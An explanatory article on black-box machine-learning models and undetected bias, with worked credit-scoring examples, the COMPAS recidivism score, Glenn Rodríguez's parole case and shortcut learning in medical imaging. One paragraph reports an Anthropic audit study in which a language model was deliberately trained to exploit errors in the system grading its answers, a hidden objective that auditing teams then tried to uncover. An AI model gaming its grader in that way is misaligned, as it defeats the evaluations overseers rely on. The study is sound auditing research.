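# Black-box machine-learning models and why bias in their training data can go undetected

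## Models, training data and the two kinds of black box

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns a rule for turning inputs into outputs from past examples, instead of using one written by a programmer. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and employers use them to sort CVs. A black-box model is one whose reasoning people cannot follow because it is too complicated, its owner keeps it secret, or both.

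The past examples are the model's training data, and they record how people and institutions behaved. If a bank's staff once treated one group of applicants worse than another, a model trained on their files can repeat that unequal treatment in new decisions. People who cannot follow how the model reaches its decisions may have trouble noticing this.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, published in a journal in 2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can understand from the start, rather than build black boxes and explain them afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence for the Financial Services Industry* (Kruse, Wunderlich and Beck, 2019) uses 22 expert interviews to identify what helps and what hinders financial firms in adopting AI.

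Rudin uses "high-stakes decisions" to mean decisions that deeply affect people's lives. European law draws a similar line. According to the European Commission's overview *AI Act*, a use of AI is high-risk if it can seriously threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include credit scoring that can lead to someone being refused a loan, software that sorts CVs, and the scoring of exams. The use matters more here than the technique, because a method that ranks films may also rank job applicants. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, which include credit scoring.

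### One loan application

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's model receives a row of numbers, called inputs: her income, her debts, the length of her credit history and the number of payments she has missed. Its output is a score. If the score is 0.18, the model estimates that 18 in every 100 applicants with figures like hers will default.

The bank trains the scoring model on its old loans. Each loan supplies the inputs as they stood when the borrower applied and a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. The label is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid, but somebody has to decide what counts as a default. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, point out that defaults differ in how much of the debt the lender recovers and how long the borrower gets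 to pay. The US Federal Reserve data they analyse count anyone who fell 90 days behind on at least one account, or who acquired a new debt-collection account or an adverse public record. A bank that drew the line at 30 days would train a different model on the same borrowers. In the book's *Introduction*, they add that creditworthiness is a concept lenders made up to deal with the problem of lending, rather than a property people have or lack.

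Training is a search for a scoring rule whose scores come close to the labels. One familiar method, least squares, looks for the rule $r$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r(x_i)-y_i\right)^2$$

where $x_i$ stands for the inputs of the $i$-th old loan and $y_i$ for its label. A score of 0.2 adds 0.04 to the sum if that borrower repaid and 0.64 if the borrower defaulted, so low scores for people who went on to default are expensive. The name for learning from labelled pairs in this way is supervised learning.

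With unlimited data, the best score for any set of inputs would be the share of borrowers with exactly those inputs who defaulted, and the model could be a lookup table. No bank has that much data. Thirty yes-or-no inputs allow more than a billion combinations, and the bank has had no borrowers with most of them. The algorithm therefore has to generalise, using patterns among existing borrowers to estimate scores for the missing combinations.

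The bank turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold and refusing applicants whose scores lie above it. The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. For illustration, Barocas and colleagues suppose that a failed loan costs the lender six times what a repaid loan earns. A loan with default probability $p$ then brings in, on average, $(1-p)-6p = 1-7p$ units of profit, which is positive only if $p$ is below one seventh, or about 14 percent. The woman's score of 0.18 is above this threshold, so the bank turns her down, even though, if the score is right, 82 of every 100 applicants like her would have repaid.

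### Counting the errors

Before the bank relies on the model, it needs to know how often the model is wrong. Testing the model on the loans used in training is unreliable, since a model can do well on them by memorising them. So the bank sets some old loans aside before training and measures the model on this held-out test set. Accuracy is the share of test cases in which the model's prediction matches the label.

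Take an invented test set of 1,000 old loans, 100 of which ended in default, and call default the "positive" outcome.

| | Borrower defaulted | Borrower repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold (refuse) | 60 | 90 |
| Score below the threshold (approve) | 40 | 810 |

The 90 are false positives, people the bank would have refused although they repaid. The false positive rate is 90 out of the 900 who repaid, or 10 percent. The 40 are false negatives, defaulters the model missed. The false negative rate is 40 out of the 100 who defaulted, or 40 percent. Accuracy is 870 out of 1,000, or 87 percent.

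A bank that approved everybody would be more accurate than the model, with 900 correct decisions out of 1,000, but it would make less profit. If a default loses six times what a repaid loan earns, approving everybody earns 900 units and loses 600, for a profit of 300, while the model's decisions earn 810 and lose 240, for a profit of 570. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, even though a false negative loses the bank money and a false positive denies a loan to an applicant who would have repaid it.

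The meaning of "positive" varies between applications, which Barocas and colleagues describe as a frequent source of confusion. In hiring, it usually means that the candidate gets the job, so a false negative is a lost opportunity, whereas in default prediction it usually means that the borrower defaults, so a lost opportunity is a false positive. In their own analysis of credit scores, however, repayment is the positive outcome, so anyone comparing error rates from two sources has to check which outcome counts as positive in each.

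Both error rates also depend on the threshold. If the bank lowers the threshold, it catches more defaulters but also refuses more people who would have repaid. AUC, short for "area under the curve", depends only on how the model ranks cases, not on the threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose two defaulters scored 0.30 and 0.15, and three people who repaid scored 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. That makes six pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. The defaulter has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.15 against 0.20), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

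### Two senses of bias

An error rate measures how often the bank's model is wrong, but not whether its scores tend to err in one direction, which is what statisticians mean by bias. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, contrasts bias with random error, which can distort any single result but balances out on average. A model that scored everyone's risk of default five points too high would be biased in this sense.

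In public debate, "bias" more often means a difference between groups that people find objectionable. This kind of bias and statistical bias can each occur without the other, and Barocas and colleagues use Amazon to illustrate both. If the company's delivery estimates were always a few hours too early, they would be statistically biased, but they need not leave any group of customers worse off than another. In a real case, a 2016 investigation of the neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery found that in many US cities a Black resident was less than half as likely as a White resident to live in one. Amazon replied that it had designed the system around efficiency and cost and that race was not an explicit factor. Outsiders do not know how the system worked, or even whether it used machine learning. But the same disparity could have arisen without any error, from perfectly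 accurate estimates of delivery costs.

The two can also occur together. When the body mass index is used to measure health risk, it tends to be too high for tall people, so its errors affect a particular group.

Statistics alone cannot settle whether a difference between groups is unfair. Barocas and colleagues remark that Amazon would not have drawn the same criticism if it had favoured ZIP codes ending in an odd digit. The areas it actually favoured matter because of the history of segregation in American cities. The law singles out certain characteristics, known as protected attributes, for similar reasons. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, for instance, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. Schwartz and colleagues explain that American courts generally define unlawful bias as either disparate treatment or disparate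 impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying a seemingly neutral rule, such as requiring more schooling than a job needs, that falls harder on a protected group.

### Two kinds of black box

One way to look for bias, in either sense, is to read the model and see what it does with its inputs. That may be impossible if the model is a black box. Rudin defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary, and some models are both.

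Deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of calculation, tend to be too complicated for a person to follow. If the developer has published the network, an outsider still knows which variables go in and what form the model has, and can study its parts to some extent. An auditor with a copy of the bank's network could check whether it takes a postcode as an input, and could run any number of made-up applicants through it. But the auditor could not tell just by inspecting the network why the woman's score came to 0.18.

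Outsiders can learn less about a model when it is secret. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Experts designed it, and it is not a machine-learning model. It uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could understand it if the company published it. The company treats it as a trade secret, and outsiders may not even be able to submit a case to a model of this kind and see the result. They can miss basic facts, such as that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, which a published formula would have made clear. COMPAS leaves this out because judges are supposed to weigh it separately, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that.

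Credit scores raise the same difficulty. The score in the Federal Reserve data is proprietary, so Barocas and colleagues cannot say what outcome, or label, its developers trained it to predict, even though they have both the scores and the repayment records.

The remedies differ too. Disclosure would help a lot with COMPAS, if Rudin is right about it, but disclosing a large neural network would only give the court a very long list of numbers. Rudin also points out that secrecy gives a company a reason to make a model more complicated than it has to be, since a rival could work out a very simple formula from its outputs.

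### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

Developers have two main ways of dealing with complexity. One is to avoid it by building an interpretable model, which is trained under constraints so that people can follow how it reaches each output. Rudin holds that no single definition of interpretability can cover every field. For records that fit in a table, such as loan files, a common constraint is to limit the model to a handful of terms, known as sparsity, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. A looser constraint might require that the score never falls as missed payments rise. That leaves much of the model obscure, so interpretability is a matter of degree.

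Rudin gives a set of rules for refusing loans as an example. The bank refuses anyone who meets at least one of these conditions:

- a credit history that is too short, together with at least one bad account
- four or more bad accounts
- a recent missed payment, together with a high proportion of accounts in arrears

If the woman meets the third condition, that condition is the actual reason for the refusal, and the bank can show it to her. Nothing else in her file could have changed the outcome. She would need to see only that condition even if the full list had hundreds, because meeting one is enough for a refusal.

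The other way is to keep the black box and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Often the method is a second, simpler model that imitates the first, and people read that instead. The woman might read in it that applicants who are behind on their current credit are more likely to default. An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the black box does. Rudin argues that fidelity can never be perfect, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and the bank would not need the black box. Her example is an explanation that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time. It is wrong in one case in ten, and the woman cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

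## Why a complex model is hard to inspect

Because the list has only three conditions for refusing a loan, a reader can also see at once what it leaves out. No condition mentions a postcode, so two applicants with the same credit record get the same answer wherever they live.

Many models for this kind of data consist of decision trees instead. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant's income is below $30,000, and each path through it leads to an end point that holds a number. A person could read a tree with 64 end points printed on a large sheet of paper. But common training methods build hundreds of trees and add or average their numbers. If the bank's model has 500 trees with up to 64 end points each, it could have as many as 32,000 end points and 31,500 questions.

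The woman's application reaches one end point in every tree. If the trees branch evenly, it passes through six questions on the way, so the full account of her score of 0.18 consists of 3,000 questions with their answers and 500 numbers. The bank could print this exact account for her, but she still would not know why it refused her, because hardly any of the 500 numbers matters much on its own and the questions overlap. For example, one tree splits applicants at an income of $30,000 and another at $31,200.

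### Inputs that act together

One way to shorten the account is to work out what each input contributes. This is easy if the inputs act separately, as in a points system where a missed payment adds the same number of points to everyone's score. But in a tree, the effect of an answer depends on the answers that came before it. A missed payment might add 0.10 to the score of someone with a short credit history and only 0.01 to the score of someone with a long one, so no single number describes its effect.

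The possible combinations multiply quickly. A model with 130 inputs has

$$\frac{130 \times 129}{2} = 8{,}385$$

pairs of inputs that could act jointly, and 357,760 groups of three. Most of them will not matter in any given model, but a reader does not know in advance which ones do.

Joint effects can also hide unequal treatment. A model might raise the scores of young applicants from one district and lower the scores of older applicants from the same district by the same amount. If the district has as many young applicants as old ones, living there makes no difference on average, and an auditor who checked the inputs one at a time would find nothing wrong. Rudin favours models with few terms partly because they let people see how the variables work together.

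### Features without names

A neural network does not even have questions to read. It consists of units, and in a common design each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative:

$$h = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{130}x_{130} + b)$$

Here $b$ is a constant that the network learns along with the weights. A small network with 130 inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output has 23,301 weights and constants. The 500 trees have more end points than that, but the network is harder to read. Each question in a tree is about something with a name, such as income, while a unit in the network's first layer mixes all 130 inputs, and a unit in the second layer mixes all 100 of those mixtures. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and nothing in that process makes a unit correspond to an idea a loan officer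 would recognise.

People can try to work out what a unit detects by looking at which inputs make its output large. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this for an image-recognition network in *Zoom In*. Some units responded to one kind of thing, such as curves or dogs' heads, but one responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. This is probably because a network can use more patterns than it has units. Patterns that rarely appear together can share units without interfering much. One pattern can also be spread over many units.

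This makes it hard to search a network for a particular bias. An auditor might find a unit in the bank's network that responds strongly to applicants from one district. The same unit may also respond to seasonal workers, so removing it would change decisions about seasonal workers from other districts too. The network may still encode the applicant's district in a combination of other units that the auditor has not examined.

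### Equally accurate models that learned different things

Two models can make nearly the same predictions for different reasons. The bank might prefer to rely on test results because its model is so hard to read, but it can't tell from the predictions alone how the model reached them.

Suppose that in the bank's old loans, almost everyone with a recent missed payment also held a certain store card, and almost nobody else did. One model learns to rely on the missed payment and another, otherwise identical, on the card. If 980 of the 1,000 test borrowers had either both or neither, the models can disagree on at most 20 loans, so their accuracies differ by at most two percentage points. But the first model may approve a new applicant who holds the card and has never missed a payment, while the second refuses. If the shop then starts offering the card to all its customers, the second model will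 start refusing reliable borrowers. The old test would not have revealed this problem because it included hardly any cardholders without a missed payment.

For *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples and in some random starting weights. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. Another test used pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent. A copy that had learned to look for shared words would get every pair wrong, because both sentences contain the same words.

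The standard test could not distinguish these copies. The researchers found the difference because they already suspected that models might rely on shared words and wrote sentences to check for this. There can be many equally good alternatives. The set of all models that come close to the best accuracy on a dataset is called the Rashomon set.

### Reading a network from the inside

Researchers have made some progress in interpreting networks' internal activity directly. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so one approach is to train a second network to rewrite the first one's activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. People then name each feature by looking at the texts or images that activate it.

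Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a method of this kind on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that the model activated features for Texas before answering Austin. To check that these features mattered, they replaced them with features for California, and the model's answer changed to Sacramento. This is much better evidence than a plausible explanation of the output, because the researchers changed a step inside the model and correctly predicted the result. But the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The second network is also an imperfect copy, so it misses part of the computation.

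A feature with a sensible name may also be less useful than it looks. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reported using such features to detect harmful requests. A much simpler detector, trained directly on the network's internal activity, did better on kinds of requests that were not in its training data. However, an auditor who does not yet suspect a particular bias cannot train such a detector for it, because they don't know what to look for and have no labelled examples.

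*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), also from Anthropic, describes an experiment closer to an auditor's task. The researchers deliberately trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that graded its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model without telling them what they had done. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective by combining several methods. The fourth could only send the model questions and read the replies, and it failed. The experiment tested only one planted fault, and auditors of real models cannot be sure that there is a bias to find. Still, the successful teams depended on access that outsiders seldom get.

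### COMPAS, a secret formula

With COMPAS, the recidivism score used in American courts, lack of access may be almost the whole difficulty. The name stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, and the company behind it, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, describe how the score works, as far as the company's guide for practitioners reveals it. Staff fill in a questionnaire of up to 137 items. The software combines some of the answers into subscales, such as history of violence, and then combines the subscales with two ages. For the risk of violent reoffending, the guide gives this formula:

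$$\begin{aligned}\text{raw score} = {} & -w_1(\text{age}) - w_2(\text{age at first arrest}) + w_3(\text{history of violence}) \\ & + w_4(\text{education and work}) + w_5(\text{history of noncompliance})\end{aligned}$$

The software converts the raw score into a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with scores in the local population. The company does not publish the weights or how the answers make up each subscale.

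Rudin does not count COMPAS as machine learning because no standard learning algorithm produced it. But Rudin, Wang and Coker report in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that its developer, Northpointe, has described the score as logistic regression on a small set of transformed inputs. Logistic regression is a standard way of estimating weights from past cases and is common in machine learning. If Northpointe set the weights that way, COMPAS is at least closely related to the simplest machine-learning models.

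Even the published COMPAS formula may be wrong. Rudin and colleagues checked it against records from Broward County, Florida. In the formula, everything except the two ages can only raise the score, so the lowest scores at each age should belong to people with no criminal history before their current arrest. If the formula treats age correctly, those scores should decrease in a straight line as age rises, but in the Florida data they follow a curve. The researchers had none of the answers on education, work or drug use, so they could not rule out every other explanation. Northpointe replied that the formula was an informal description for practitioners, and that the guide was not meant to explain how it transforms the variables. The shape of the relationship with age matters because a well-known dispute over whether COMPAS depends on race is partly about how analysts allow for age.

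The company also points out that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and scoring, but the defendant does not. In Wisconsin, a report containing a COMPAS score must warn the court that the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors. Eric Loomis, who was sentenced to six years in prison after COMPAS rated him high risk, challenged this secrecy. The state's supreme court rejected his claims in 2016, stressing that the score was only advisory. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett has pointed out that if the formula is secret, the judge who is supposed to weigh the advice understands it no better than the defence.

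### Errors in the form

Secrecy also makes it harder to catch ordinary mistakes in the inputs. Rudin calculates how likely such mistakes could be. Suppose a person filling in a form with 130 entries gets each one wrong 1 percent of the time, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all 130 are right is $0.99^{130}$, or about 0.27, so the form has about a 73 percent chance of containing at least one error.

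This overstates the risk for any single COMPAS score. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that most of the 137 items concern people's needs, such as treatment, and that the risk score has only six inputs. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score depends on at most 26 of the items. Both figures can be right if some of the six inputs are subscales, because each subscale combines several answers. A mistake in any of those answers can affect the score.

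| Entries behind the score | Chance of at least one error, at 1% per entry |
|---|---|
| 3 (age, sex and prior offences) | 3% |
| 6 | 6% |
| 26 | 23% |
| 130 | 73% |
| 137 | 75% |

The 1 percent rate is an assumption, and many errors would not change the final score. Wrong data can also cause harm when the formula is public. Rudin and colleagues mention a transparent scoring system in which it contributed to the release of a man who then committed a murder while on bail. But a person who knows the formula can recalculate the score and see whether a mistake changed it. In the Florida records, the researchers found many people with long criminal histories and low COMPAS scores, but could not tell whether these were errors.

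### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

One prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, showed that an answer had changed his COMPAS score. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer with the Legal Aid Society in New York, described his case in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). Police arrested Rodríguez when he was sixteen, and a court convicted him of second-degree murder for his part in an armed robbery that left a car dealership employee dead. Twenty-six years later, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction and had a job and a home waiting for him. The parole board turned him down in July 2016, and its concerns included his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

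New York's version of the questionnaire covers misconduct twice. It includes the prisoner's official disciplinary record, and the evaluator also answers question 19, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" Rodríguez's evaluator had ticked yes. Without the weights, Rodríguez could not know whether this had affected his score, so he compared his results with those of other prisoners. He found one whose answers matched his own except on question 19. Another prisoner's score had dropped from 8 to 1 in a reassessment in which that answer changed from yes to no.

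A member of the prison staff agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody issued a new score. Rodríguez returned to the board in January 2017 with his old score, and this time the board granted him parole.

Rudin's slides for a 2021 talk, *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, attribute the first refusal to a miscalculated score, but the record supports a slightly weaker claim. As far as anyone outside the company can tell, the software calculated correctly from a wrong answer, and that answer was an evaluator's judgement rather than a typing error. The board also had other things to consider, and it later released Rodríguez with the same score. Publishing the weights would have spared him his investigation, but it would not have made the prison correct the form.

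A good score does not guarantee release in New York either. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* covers 168 transcripts of hearings that ended in a refusal, and in 85 percent of them the prisoner had a low COMPAS score for violence and arrest. The board therefore often refuses people for other reasons, though the sample is not representative and leaves out everyone the board released, so it cannot show how much a low score helps. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that when a model advises an official, accountability requires examining both how the model reached its output and what the official did with it, and Rodríguez could see little of either.

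The board still used a version called COMPAS Re-entry in 2023, when the law professor Martha Rayner criticised its secrecy in an opinion piece that Fordham Law News noted in *Times Union* (2023). ProPublica reports that a new law in Louisiana gives much of the state parole board's power to a risk score called TIGER, which keeps thousands of prisoners from early release and does not account for their efforts at rehabilitation.

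Wexler's article gives some reason to doubt that companies need secrecy in court to stop rivals from copying their work, as they say they do. The maker of STRmix, a program that analyses DNA evidence, lets defendants examine its source code under a protective order, and claimed 54 percent of the American market. New York City's medical examiner fought for years to keep the code of its own DNA program secret. When a federal judge ordered the city to show it to one defendant, expert witnesses promptly found an undisclosed function likely to help prosecutors.

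### BreezoMeter and the California fires

Unlike COMPAS, BreezoMeter's air-quality model was both secret and based on machine learning. Google began showing the company's readings in its search results in March 2018. Within about a day of Search Engine Roundtable's report on the launch, the site's *Google Air Quality & Pollution Widget Smells Off?* (2018) noted that Beijing's air had gone from terrible to excellent. That looked odd, though air over a city can clear quickly when the wind changes.

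The more serious case came during that year's wildfires in California. According to Rudin, BreezoMeter's model rated the air as good and ideal for outdoor activities, while several other models rated it as dangerous and people reported ash on their cars. She adds that the US Environmental Protection Agency's free index would have been reliable.

The disagreement with other models is the better evidence. An official at Sacramento's air-quality agency told CapRadio (2018) that smoke can be visible overhead without being at ground level, so what people see may not match a correct reading. The public index has faults too. Physics Today's *Bay Area wildfires expose weaknesses of air quality warning system* describes how, partly because of reporting delays, the index stayed green for hours while San Francisco's air visibly worsened.

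The delay is a fault outsiders could identify. Google now gives users similar information about its own readings on a help page. Where there is room for only one number, some products show the reading from the nearest monitoring station, which may not match the air at the user's location. With BreezoMeter in 2018, people outside the company could not tell whether the problem was in a monitoring station, another input or the rule the model had learned, and Rudin expects that they never will.

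## How bias gets from past records into a model

Training rewards a model for matching the labels in its data, so the model will learn a bad rule from faulty records even when the software works perfectly. These faults can enter the model in several ways, which harm different people.

### Past decisions as labels

The bank trains its model on whether borrowers repaid. It could instead use its loan officers' decisions, labeling each refused application 1. These decisions are convenient because the bank has one on file for every applicant, including those who never got a loan, but the model would learn to predict what the officers decided, whether or not they were right.

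Suppose that among applicants with a certain income and credit record, the officers refused 60 percent of those from one district and 40 percent of those from elsewhere. The scores that best fit these labels are 0.60 and 0.40. If the bank then refuses everyone who scores above 0.5, it refuses all of these applicants from the district and none of the others. The gap in refusal rates grows from 20 percentage points to 100, and the applicants from the district lose the chance of getting a lenient officer.

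Medical records contain decisions like this too. In *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn that models can learn and amplify past discrimination in how often doctors referred patients to specialists or how long they took to diagnose them.

### Labels that stand in for something else

What developers want to predict is often unrecorded, so they train the model on a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in its place. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples cost in place of need for care and a documented diagnosis in place of disease. One widely used American algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs, and it underestimated how ill Black patients were.

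Models that predict reoffending are usually trained with arrest as the label. If two people commit the same offences but one lives in a neighbourhood that police patrol twice as often, that person is more likely to have arrests on file. Those arrests add to the criminal history that goes into the model, and they also count as reoffending in the label it learns from. The model therefore learns partly where police patrol, so it may predict arrests very well and still overstate the risk of crime for everyone in the more heavily patrolled neighbourhood.

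### Untested patients stored as healthy

A patient who has a disease but is never tested for it can be wrongly labeled as disease-free. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 people with the same disease, and doctors test 80 of those 100 in one group but only 40 in the other. If the database stores "no diagnosis" as "no disease", the recorded rates are 8 percent and 4 percent, and a model trained on them learns that the less-tested group has half the risk. If a clinic then uses the model's scores to decide whom to test, it will test that group even less, and its future records will understate the group's risk even more.

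This problem, also called "disparate censorship", harms people who already have trouble getting care. Adebamowo and colleagues list it among the recurrent failures of health data research. It is harder to spot than the gap in a bank's files, where a refused applicant's repayment record is blank.

### Too few cases

Correct labels do not help a group much if the group has few records. Suppose that frequent job changes predict default for most borrowers but not for seasonal workers, who change jobs every year. If 20 of the bank's 1,000 old loans went to seasonal workers, treating them like everyone else can raise the model's overall error rate by at most 2 percentage points, so training does little to make the model learn an exception for them.

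Interpretable models have this problem too. Rudin describes a way of training short rule-based models that keeps an extra condition only if it reduces the error rate by some minimum, such as one percentage point. A condition that applied only to a group with fewer than 1 percent of the loans could never meet that one-point minimum.

Zeng and colleagues mention systems for diagnosing skin conditions that are less accurate on darker skin because developers trained them largely on images of light-skinned people. *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI* describes a small experiment comparing networks that outline the prostate on scans, each trained on a different proportion of Black and White patients. The network trained only on White patients did significantly better on White patients, and an equal mix gave the best results for both groups. The quality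 of the outlines varied less among Black patients as the training set included more of them.

However, more data does not always close the gap. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier chest X-ray research that found under-representation alone did not explain racial differences in accuracy.

### Deleting a protected attribute

Deleting protected attributes, such as ethnicity, before training may not keep bias out of a model, because other inputs, known as proxy variables, can carry the same information.

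Suppose the loan officers whose decisions trained the model were 10 percentage points more likely to refuse minority applicants than others with the same finances. The bank deletes ethnicity from the data but keeps the district. In district A, 80 percent of applicants belong to the minority, and in district B, 10 percent do. Among applicants with the same finances, the officers' prejudice raised the refusal rate by 8 points in A and by 1 point in B, so the model learns to score people in A 0.07 higher than people in B. Minority applicants in B escape most of the penalty, while the 20 percent of applicants in A who are not in the minority receive the same penalty as their neighbours. If the bank adds more inputs that differ between the groups, the model can match the officers' pattern more closely.

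Kurshan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Current and Emerging Challenges of Developing Fair and Ethical AI*, say that financial technology firms use thousands of features for credit scoring and lending. They list reports of lenders using people's dating status, text messages and typing speed, and say that such digital footprints can reveal age, race, gender and disability. Even data with no obvious social content can reveal such traits. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from their vital signs alone.

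### Race in X-rays

An auditor can check which columns in the bank's table correlate with ethnicity, but an X-ray has no columns to check. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists widely assume they cannot do themselves. The networks reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays and remained accurate on images from hospitals that had not supplied any training data. On mammograms the AUC was 0.81.

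The researchers then tried to work out what information the networks were using to predict race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' recorded diseases reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks could still predict race after the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the image to remove information about bone density, and in most cases they did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. They even succeeded on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. These tests did not identify what a hospital would have to remove from its images to hide a patient's race from a model.

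Later research suggests that much of the signal comes from how hospitals take and process the images. *RadDiff* (2026) concludes that non-biological differences largely explain how networks recognise race. In heart scans, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks relied mostly on features outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and image artefacts. In heart ultrasound, by contrast, the networks in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* were much less accurate at predicting race than age or sex, and did not do well at other institutions. Equipment probably doesn't fully explain the X-ray results, though, since Gichoya and colleagues got similar results with images from a single type of machine and a single hospital location.

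None of this proves that a network trained to find disease uses race to do so. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) tested this on chest X-rays and found that networks trained to diagnose a single disease carried about as much information about race as a network trained on ordinary photographs, so they had learned to use race to a minor degree, if at all. Gichoya and colleagues write that models appear to use their ability to recognise race in ways that produce different health outcomes, but their own experiments did not test this claim. They base it partly on earlier studies in which X-ray models missed disease more often in Black and female patients. Those unequal errors could have another cause, such as undertesting.

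### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to what the model is meant to predict. The store card that happened to go with missed payments was one, and medical images contain many. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists surgeons' ink marks next to skin lesions, chest drains, the make of the scanner, and the letters that mark the left and right sides of the body. For *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture Using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, researchers trained networks on 17,587 X-rays to predict fractures, five patient traits and 14 facts about how the hospital worked. The networks could predict all of them to some extent, and identified the scanner model with a perfect AUC of 1.00.

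Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a network using a shortcut and worked out how. They wanted to know whether a network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays would work at a hospital that had supplied none of its training data, which to their knowledge nobody had tested. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 percent of the images were labelled as showing pneumonia, against 1.2 percent at NIH and 1.0 percent in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to go to the X-ray room. The labelling software also counted an image as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

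The researchers trained a network on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

There was a clue in the results from the two training hospitals. On NIH images alone the AUC was 0.733, and on Mount Sinai images alone it was 0.805. The network was better on the mixture than on either part. This is possible because AUC counts pairs, each made up of one patient with pneumonia and one without, and in the mixture the two patients often come from different hospitals. The sizes of the test sets and the rates of pneumonia give roughly these shares:

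| Patient with pneumonia | Patient without pneumonia | Share of pairs | Result if the network only knows the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73% | always right |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18% | a guess |
| NIH | NIH | 7% | a guess |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 2% | always wrong |

A ranking that put every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at a single lung, would therefore be right about 86 percent of the time. Zech and colleagues calculated an AUC of 0.861 for it. Now replace the guesses within each hospital with the network's actual success rates there:

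$$0.73 + 0.18 \times 0.805 + 0.07 \times 0.733 \approx 0.93$$

The network scored almost exactly this, as one would expect if it first sorted patients by hospital and then detected pneumonia moderately well within each one.

To confirm that a network could recognise the hospitals, the researchers trained one to do only that. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that contribute most to the output, highlighted the corners, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side. But the token was not essential, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of about 36 squares per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

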